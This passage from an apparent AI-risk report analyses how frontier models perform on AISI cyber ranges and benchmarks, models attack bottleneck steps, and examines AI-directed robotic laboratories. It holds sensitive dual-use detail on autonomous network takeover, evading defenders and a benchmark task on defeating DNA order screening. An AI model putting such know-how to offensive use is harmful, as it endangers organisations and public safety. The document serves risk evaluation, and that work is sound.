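|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
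| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed more than half of the 32 steps, on average, even in the runs it failed. It completed all 32 in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18.

Ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is further evidence that it was better.

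Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A small gain in per-step reliability could explain the whole improvement on The Last Ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failed step ended the run, an agent would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three runs in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six. A slight improvement at each step can therefore greatly raise the completion rate on a long task.

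AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network.

### A range without a planted route

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately included a route to takeover. AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't solved it in any.

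The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered networks for corporate systems, management and research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The agent started on an attacker's machine with access to the network but no login. It had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a stored credential of their administrator.

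AISI gave the agents this goal and no further guidance. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut one other run short. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but they rule out luck as an explanation for the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

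The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had planned. The agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so they effectively began inside the network, though without a login. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

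### How fast the results are improving

AISI also measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can complete 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate covers narrow tasks, each in its own self-contained set-up. It excludes the ranges because AISI had only two of them in May.

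In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

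The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't measure the upper limit of its ability.

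Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Lyptus Research tested hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method, so the estimates share some assumptions. Even so, recent doubling times were between about four and six months on three different sets of tasks.

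Horizons are harder to compare when reports require different levels of reliability. Lyptus found that the best models of early 2026 could do tasks of about three hours with 50% reliability. If an agent's chance of failing is the same in every hour of work, that equals about 79% reliability on a one-hour task, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5. The same agent would therefore have a horizon of just under one hour in a report that required 80% reliability.

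### Choices that move a score

An agent can earn substantial partial credit without ever completing an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50% of the steps in The Last Ones but 0% of the runs. The share of steps completed is useful for tracking progress, because models improve for a long time before any of them finishes a run. The share of runs completed is closer to what an attacker cares about, although an intruder who gets halfway through a network may already be able to steal something valuable.

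An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, if the runs are independent. An attacker who can choose among many victims may need only one success, so the average success rate understates the danger. But if the victim notices the first attempt and closes the security gap, the 66% figure overstates the danger.

The token limit has a large effect on measured ability. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap. On The Last Ones, results were still improving as agents approached the limit of 100 million tokens.

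**Tools** matter in a similar way. For its narrow tasks, AISI deliberately uses a simple *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the agents, unlike an attacker, couldn't look up research or download a program they lacked.

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. This is sensible for measuring ability, since a model that refuses a task would otherwise look like one that can't do it. But the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released version. The public may later have access to similar abilities without safeguards. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects openly downloadable models to have comparable cyber abilities during 2027, and a developer can't force safeguards on people who run a model themselves.

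The **absence of defenders** is probably the most important choice. The Last Ones had no defenders, so an agent lost nothing by setting off an alert. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to investigate or respond. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, which would have given such a team almost two days to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was short enough to finish overnight. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so rising scores on undefended ranges may exaggerate how much better models have become at attacking a company that is watching for intruders.

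### Do the tests overstate or understate ability?

Ranges may well make attacks look too easy. Besides the missing defenders and the favourable starting position, Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in various targets but couldn't break into fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network that AISI calls hardened may be easier to attack than the targets Irregular describes that way.

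The opposite worry is weak *elicitation*, which means that the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong within the year, which suggests that even specialists tend to underestimate these models. AISI believes the models can probably do more than its tests have shown.

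Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. A completed run proves that the agent can do at least that much under those conditions, and better elicitation could only raise the measured ability. The run doesn't measure the agent's chance of success against a real company, which depends on defences the range lacks. A failed run is weaker evidence, since the agent might have succeeded with more money or better tools.

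Real networks also vary a great deal. Haigh warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Results from the range could therefore understate the risk to companies with less secure networks.

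### What a person gains from the agent

An agent's score doesn't measure uplift, because the test includes no human user and no baseline for what that person could do without the agent. If an agent finishes a range in six runs out of ten, a professional who would finish nine out of ten by hand would mainly save time. A beginner who would finish none could gain 60 percentage points, but only if they can set up the agent, choose a target and get the access that the range provided.

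A person working with the agent can also change its score. A skilled operator might get a stuck agent working again, while a beginner might interrupt a sound approach because it looks wrong. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers' frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI for cyberattacks. Testing the agent alone can't show whether such groups or beginners would benefit more.

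Studies of people using hacking agents are rare. In one, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single computer science student for almost a year. She had taken only one university course in cybersecurity and had never entered a hacking competition or tested a network's security. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent framework, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

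The student first practised on puzzles from an Austrian hacking league. She then attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, a national competition, in a reconstruction of its environment. They ranged from beginner level to hard. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the original challenges, asking whether they had solved each one, how long it had taken and how many approaches had failed.

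Schachner and Wachter report that the agent made it easier for the student to get started by giving her an overview, a structure to follow and guidance along the way. With its help, she tried many strategies and spent little time on each. They also raise concerns about how far beginners should trust the agent and how dependent on it they might become.

The study can't estimate uplift because the student never attempted the same challenges without the agent. The comparison group can't serve as a baseline because its members had different experience and most of them already used some form of AI, though only 10% used autonomous agents. They also reported their own solution times, and some answered only part of the survey. The researchers sensibly ran no significance test, since one person's results can't be treated as a sample or an average.

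She was also an unusual novice, having spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems. She would already have known much of what stops a true beginner, such as how to use a command line or how machines connect. She was one of the paper's two authors, and her co-author, who analysed her written reflections, already knew the tool and its developers.

The study began at the end of 2024, so much of its evidence predates the models that finished The Last Ones. A current agent might do far more of the work, and a beginner using it might achieve more while learning less about hacking. Competition puzzles provide a target that is legal to attack and known to have a flaw, so even a large gain on them would not show whether the student could have found a real victim, broken into its network and remained unnoticed.

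## Which steps of an attack does AI help have to reach?

AI help raises an attacker's chance of success most at the steps where attackers usually fail, and saves the most effort at the steps that take the most work. Analysts call both kinds *bottleneck steps*. Even excellent help with a quick, easy step changes little. The bottlenecks vary with the attack and the attacker, and with whether the analyst identifies them by failures or by effort.

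### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker needs all of them. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the five chances:

P = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.022

The attacker succeeds about 2.2% of the time. These figures are invented, and so are the improvements below.

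| What AI changes | Chance of success | Success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% | 1 |
| Raises the second step from 0.5 to 0.9 | 3.9% | 1.8 |
| Raises the third step from 0.1 to 0.6 | 13.0% | 6 |
| An agent does the first three steps, at 0.9 each | 35.0% | about 16 |

Raising the second step's chance of success by 40 percentage points less than doubles the attacker's overall chance, while raising the third step's by 50 points multiplies it by six. Improving a step multiplies the overall chance by the ratio of the step's new chance to its old one, so the gain is at most 1 divided by the step's current chance. Perfect help with the first step would multiply the overall chance by 1.1, and perfect help with the third would multiply it by 10.

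The agent does no better than the person at the first step, but its 1.8-fold gain at the second and 9-fold gain at the third combine to about 16-fold. The person still does the last two steps, which would limit the attack's success rate to 48% even if the agent never failed.

### A ceiling on speed

AI can also let an attacker make more attempts. If the attacker's time is the only constraint and AI takes over a share *s* of the labour, the attacker can run at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many attacks. That is 5 times as many if AI does 80% of the labour, and 10 times as many if it does 90%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic estimated that AI did between 80% and 90% of the work in the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

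The share of the work that AI does has to be measured in hours rather than steps, because an AI that does four steps out of five may save only half the time. Supervision also reduces the maximum speedup. If AI does 80% of the labour but checking its work takes the operator 10% of the original time, the maximum falls from 5 times to 3.3 times.

If the agent in the five-step example also did 80% of the labour, the number of successful attacks would still rise by much less than 80-fold, the figure obtained by assuming five times as many attempts, each about 16 times as likely to succeed. Without AI, only 4 or 5 attempts in 100 reach the fourth step, compared with 73 with the agent. A person who does the last two steps by hand would therefore have about 16 times as much of that work per attempt, and would run out of time long before achieving an 80-fold increase.

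### Counting the cost of each phase

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Their four-stage framework, published in 2025, borrows from how economists measure inflation. It takes a "basket" of typical attacks and tracks how AI changes the cost of each part of those attacks.

The researchers first chose the basket. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's threat analysts and its security business Mandiant. They settled on seven types of attack:

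- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. This is a sensible way to choose what to monitor, but it means the results can't show how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

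In the second stage, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, partly by asking ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks. These included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of labour and the direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI. The researchers valued the labour at $500,000 a year. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

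| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came for) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
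| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

On these averages, AI that made weaponization and reconnaissance free would still leave about 45% of the cost, so the same money would buy a little over twice as many attacks. Google DeepMind mentioned a tenfold cut in cost in its cyber threshold at the time. To reach that, AI would have to eliminate the entire cost of at least five of the seven phases. A tenfold cut is therefore more plausible from an agent that can work through most of an attack than from a tool that excels at one phase.

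These averages are sensitive to single attacks. Without the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020, the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The averages also depend on the choice of attacker. A phase that costs a Google specialist little may be beyond a beginner, so the survey is better evidence of how AI could save skilled attackers time than of what it could newly enable beginners to do.

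The third stage is to test AI on the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. In their own test, they used 50 unpublished hacking challenges and reported only success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It could issue at most 30 commands per challenge. The researchers concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, which was reasonable for that model but can't be extended to current ones.

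The fourth stage should combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. The researchers published a colour-coded chart of possible savings by attack type and phase, but no numerical score. A success rate is hard to convert into money saved. If an agent solves 30% of malware tasks, it might save an attacker 30% of that work, or almost none if the attacker has to check every program and rewrite most of them.

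### Choosing which steps to test

Developers can't test every step, so many concentrate on suspected bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes these bottleneck assessments, which rely on experts to identify the main obstacles, from *relative capability assessments*, which compare a new model with an older one the developer has already judged safe enough to release.

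Comparing models is easier, but it can miss a bottleneck. A new model could score lower than the old one on four steps of an attack and much higher on the fifth, and still have a lower average. The Forum's example of a reassuring result is a model that scores *consistently* lower on biology benchmarks, which is a stricter test than a lower average but still covers only the steps that have a benchmark.

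The obstacles the Frontier Model Forum identifies in biology include a lack of know-how, which advice can ease, and the lack of a laboratory, which it can't. For cyber, the Forum wrote in February 2026 that critical bottlenecks may occur at any stage of the attack chain. Nearly every member company's framework treats the discovery of zero-day flaws as a major marker. The Forum suggests finding other bottlenecks through workshops, simulated incidents and data from real breaches, then concentrating safeguards on the steps that most obstruct attackers.

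The Frontier Model Forum does not say what kind of gain should count. AI might help thousands of novices a little, so that together they overwhelm defenders, or it might help a single group enough to carry out one enormous attack. These cases can have different bottlenecks. For example, saving a little labour on a step that attackers repeat for every victim matters a great deal in the first case but perhaps not at all in the second.

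### Estimating every step

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing a route to harm into measurable steps, which could reveal a step where people rarely succeed without AI. Murray and colleagues divided nine kinds of cyberattack into such steps, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

In one of their scenarios, a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. The researchers estimated the group's chance of success at each step without AI, using published incident data and an expert's review. The table's last column is 1 divided by the most likely estimate. Perfect help with that step could multiply the chance of success by at most this number.

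| Step | Most likely estimate | Plausible range | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% | 1.67 |
| Running their own programs | 50% | 20–90% | 2.00 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% | 1.43 |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% | 1.18 |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 1.54 |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% | 1.11 |
| Keeping contact with the machines | 90% | 80–100% | 1.11 |
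| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 1.18 |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 60–90% | 1.25 |

Multiplying the most likely estimates gives a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. The researchers assumed that ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year and that each success causes about $800,000 of damage, so the expected damage is roughly $102 million a year.

No step in this attack is as hard as the 10% step in the invented example. Making the hardest step certain to succeed would only double the group's success rate. Raising every step's chance of success by 8% of its current value, for example from 50% to 54%, would also double it. An AI system that helps slightly with every step could therefore add as much risk as one that solves the hardest step completely, and a test of the hardest step alone would miss that risk.

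Murray and colleagues also included reconnaissance and the preparation of tools, but gave both a 100% chance of success. Google DeepMind's experts attributed more than half of an attack's cost to roughly the same two activities. The estimates are compatible, partly because these criminals get much of their software from a ransomware supplier, and partly because a step that almost always succeeds can still account for much of the cost. A group that can't prepare its tools never begins the attack, so its failure reduces the number of attempts rather than the success rate.

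### How uncertain the estimates are

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine human experts to predict how each factor in the ransomware scenario would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular hacking benchmark tasks. They also had a language model make these predictions for all nine scenarios while playing five kinds of security specialist, because expert panels are slow and expensive. One human expert checked the language model's answers for implausible values.

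The simulated experts' answers implied that AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall may come from the method.

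For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers gave a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year with the AI of the time, a difference of about 200 times. With an AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The human experts predicted much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

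Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their results are more useful for showing where experts disagree. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. On average, the simulated experts' estimates of those chances were within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The chances of success at each step are therefore less disputed than the total damage. But the estimates of these chances could all be wrong in the same direction, since nobody has measured them directly.

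### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps gives the wrong overall success rate if the steps are correlated. Suppose half of companies have poor security and half have good security. An attack has two steps, and at each one the attacker succeeds 90% of the time against a poorly protected company and 10% of the time against a well-protected one. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably inside a poorly protected company and will probably pass the second as well. An attacker who can recognise the poorly protected companies and attacks only those succeeds 81% of the time.

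Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each step *given* success at the one before. In the two-company example, that chance is 82% for the second step, and 50% × 82% gives the correct 41%. The experts have to make this adjustment in their heads. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists two tools that are more formal. Bayesian networks map how one event affects the chance of another, and copulas describe how uncertain quantities vary together. With both tools, someone still has to estimate how strong the connections are.

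Attackers can also switch to another way of completing a step. In the five-step example, suppose the attacker could also get past the third step by some other means, such as paying someone, and that this works half the time. If the two ways are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance of passing the third step is already 55% without AI. If AI raises the original way's chance of working from 10% to 60%, the chance of passing the step rises to 80%, which multiplies the attack's chance of success by about 1.5 instead of 6. An analyst who overlooks the alternative will overstate what AI adds.

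Criminals sometimes drop a step from an attack. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal victims' data and encrypt their files, but according to Murray and colleagues it increasingly just steals data. Removing the encryption step from their ransomware table raises the chance of success from 6.4% to 8.0% with no help from AI, though the group might earn less from each victim. Each of their models contains a single route and leaves out how defenders would respond, so the models can't capture such changes without revision.

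AI help can also change which step is the bottleneck. In the invented example, once the third step's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the second step, at 0.5, becomes the hardest. A developer who kept testing only the third step would be measuring further help that could multiply the attack's overall chance of success by at most 1.7.

Something similar seems to have happened in AI hacking tests. In Rodriguez and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at avoiding detection and attribution (40% success) and worst at exploiting software flaws (about 6%). In Irregular's 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, evasion was the weaker of the two skills. The challenges may have differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a list of bottlenecks from early 2025 would be a poor guide to where the newest agents are weak. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep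 updating threat models with data from tests and incidents.

A harder problem is that evaluators may not have tested the step that matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators paid much more attention to exploiting software flaws than to reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a network. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for manipulating people, which is central to phishing. For moving between machines and negotiating a ransom, they used the closest benchmark and acknowledged that it was a poor fit.

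To save the experts' time, the researchers also didn't ask how AI would change any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Perfect help with one of these steps would multiply an attack's chance of success by at most 1.18, so leaving one out is reasonable. But the ransomware scenario has four of them, and perfect help with all four would multiply the chance of success by 1.7, about as much as perfect help with getting in.

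End-to-end tests on a cyber range avoid some of this, because an agent can't finish without completing every necessary step, including any that the evaluators forgot to list. But they can't reveal bottlenecks outside the range, such as finding a suitable victim or getting the ransom paid.

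## Why do digital and physical attacks differ?

An agent's commands can act directly on the target of a digital attack, but in a physical attack a person or a machine has to turn the agent's output into something material, which takes supplies, equipment and time. AI has therefore helped with physical attacks mostly by providing information.

Robotic laboratories are starting to change this. In the main experiments published in 2025 and 2026, AI systems decided what to try and robots did some of the bench work, but people still prepared the materials and kept the process working.

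### Five properties compared

Biologists often describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) places the move from digital to physical at the build phase. A cyberattack doesn't require that move, because what the attacker produces does its damage in digital form.

| Property | Digital attack | Physical attack |
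|---|---|---|
| Reach of the agent's tools | Commands can run on the victim's own computers | Commands stop at a supplier, a robot or a person, who has to do the rest |
| Cost of a failed try | Usually a little computing time, unless it alerts the victim | Materials and laboratory time, and sometimes an injury |
| Speed of feedback | Often seconds | Often days or weeks |
| Copying a success | A working program costs almost nothing to copy, though it may fail on a victim who has fixed the flaw | Every repeat takes new materials and work, and may turn out differently |
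| Visibility to others | Mainly the victim, and any company whose AI or network the attacker uses | Suppliers, carriers and laboratory staff, often before the attack begins |

These properties reinforce each other, because fast feedback is most useful when another try is cheap. A laboratory can make up for slow feedback by running many samples at once, but it can't use the result of one sample to improve the others in the same batch.

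Samples in a batch may also fail together, for example if they all contain the same spoiled ingredient.

Copying is where the two kinds of attack differ most, since even a baker with a perfect recipe needs flour for every loaf.

Digital and physical attacks differ in visibility partly because the attackers risk exposure at different stages. A digital attacker mostly risks exposure once they interact with the victim's network. Someone preparing a physical attack can stay away from the victim for months, but may have to order supplies from businesses that can refuse or report the order.

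The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions on both sides. An agent with only one stolen password may lose its access after a single mistake, and some laboratory tests are cheap and quick. Automation could also change several entries in the right-hand column.

### AI systems that direct experiments

In the simplest arrangement, an AI system proposes experiments and people do them. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which scientists used GPT-5 to look for ways to improve molecular cloning, a routine way of copying DNA in bacteria. They carried out its suggestions and uploaded the results, which GPT-5 used to suggest more experiments. Each cycle took one or two days.

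With GPT-5's changes, the scientists got 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. A simple change in how they handled the bacteria gave a 36-fold gain on its own, and a more original change to the chemistry gave a 2.6-fold gain. Many other promising reactions did less well when the scientists repeated them, because the first round of tests had measured each one only once. GPT-5 worked without scientific guidance, but people did all the lab work, so its help was information uplift.

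The project also tested a robot that converts plain-English instructions into bench work. One of GPT-5's modified procedures beat the standard one by a factor of 2.13 when the robot did both, and by 2.39 when people did. The robot could therefore show which procedure was better, which is useful for research, but it was much worse at making the product, yielding only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

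In a second project, robots did far more of the work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' *cloud laboratory* in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software while robots execute the experiments.

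The goal was to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures and the robots tested them. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the lowest published cost of $698.

| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures, interpreting results and planning the next round | GPT-5 |
| Dispensing liquids, incubating the mixtures and measuring the protein | Robots |
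| Writing the robots' procedures | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | Staff |
| Finding suppliers for extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested | Staff |
| Improving the DNA and cell extract between rounds | Staff |
| Retesting leading mixtures in small tubes | Staff, by hand |

The record cost came from the tests in tubes, so even the headline result depended on manual work. OpenAI acknowledges that people had to oversee improvements to the procedure and the handling of ingredients, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. The project as a whole therefore needed more than the "minimal to no active human participation" that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says autonomous laboratories need to run experiments, though that description may fit a single robotic run.

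In the experiments that went ahead, Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates of mixtures GPT-5 designed. But software had already rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules, and to allow for these rejections, the team had generated twice as many designs as it needed. The low error rate is therefore due to both GPT-5 and the checking software.

It's also unclear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the model gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The staff also introduced better DNA and cell extract in that round. Neither this project nor the cloning one compared GPT-5 with scientists who had the same equipment and time but no AI, so while both are good evidence that a model can direct useful laboratory work, they are weak evidence of how much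 it adds.

The robots greatly increased the number of mixtures tested, to about 160 a day on average, but feedback remained slow. A mixture usually took 20 hours to incubate. GPT-5 could revise its approach only between rounds, and the last three rounds took two months, or roughly three weeks each.

### Agents that operate robots and biological software

Smith and colleagues chose not to have GPT-5 write the robots' procedures, so their study doesn't show whether the model could have done so. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark with three tasks: writing code for a robot that handles liquids, designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, and defeating the screening of DNA orders. They ran eight models as agents and, for comparison, recruited biologists who could program.

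The biologists had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI. They averaged 20% on the robot task, 33% on DNA design and 22% on screening. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs.

Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published procedure. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused it every time, although the prompt hid the task's purpose.

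Only 9 to 13 experts completed each task, and they scored low partly because the tasks require skill in both biology and programming. A laboratory could split this work between two people, but an agent with both skills could save a lone attacker a lot of time or make a step possible.

To check the robot task in a real laboratory, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a standard DNA assembly. A person told the model where the materials were, sent it photographs of the robot and passed on any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%, so the test shows that this approach can work but not how reliably.

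The test also shows that one physical task can give an agent fast feedback on its code and slow feedback on its biology. When the code wouldn't run, the model got an error message and consistently fixed the fault on the next try. To find out whether the DNA was right, the researchers had to put it into bacteria, wait for them to grow and have the DNA sequenced.

Developers still use parts of this benchmark. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the benchmark's two DNA tasks. These tasks measure whether an agent can prepare for physical work, not whether the work would succeed.

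A related worry is that agents could operate specialised biological software for people who don't understand it. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. Many scored around 80% when asked which program suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. The models could often use the two programs in the study, but most couldn't do so consistently. They frequently failed because they mishandled data or made other mistakes when working on their own.

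Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the user gave the agent, and more detail didn't reliably help. Many of the agent's mistakes had little to do with biology, so an expert might gain less from supervising an agent than one would expect.

Another RAND study, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), went further and had a design physically made. Eight models worked with a simulated version of a desktop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Models older than GPT-5 consistently missed a routine design step, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled it reliably. RAND had one harmless design made, and the bacteria that received it glowed green as intended. That design came from an agent running on o3, one of the models that usually missed the step, so either the design was an exception or the agent had help.

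Models remain less dependable at predicting the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI tests this with LabWorkBench, in which models predict how changes to real laboratory procedures affect their results. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers to scientists, scored 63.2%.

### Could an agent buy the physical steps?

Automation could erode the physical barrier if agents can hire others to do the physical work. Agents can already design some experiments and write some robot code, and the phone-use agents that Sun and colleagues tested could place and pay for orders. If a laboratory sells its work through software, an agent could use that software to have the laboratory's robots run an experiment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) cites the concern that someone could design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots execute it in another.

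This would also be a problem for existing controls. A paper from SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, describes cloud laboratories as a new business model that challenges export controls. One reason is that a customer may send instructions and get data back without ever receiving any equipment.

Cost may also become less of an obstacle. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. But this only covers the cost of running a laboratory that somebody has already built and staffed.

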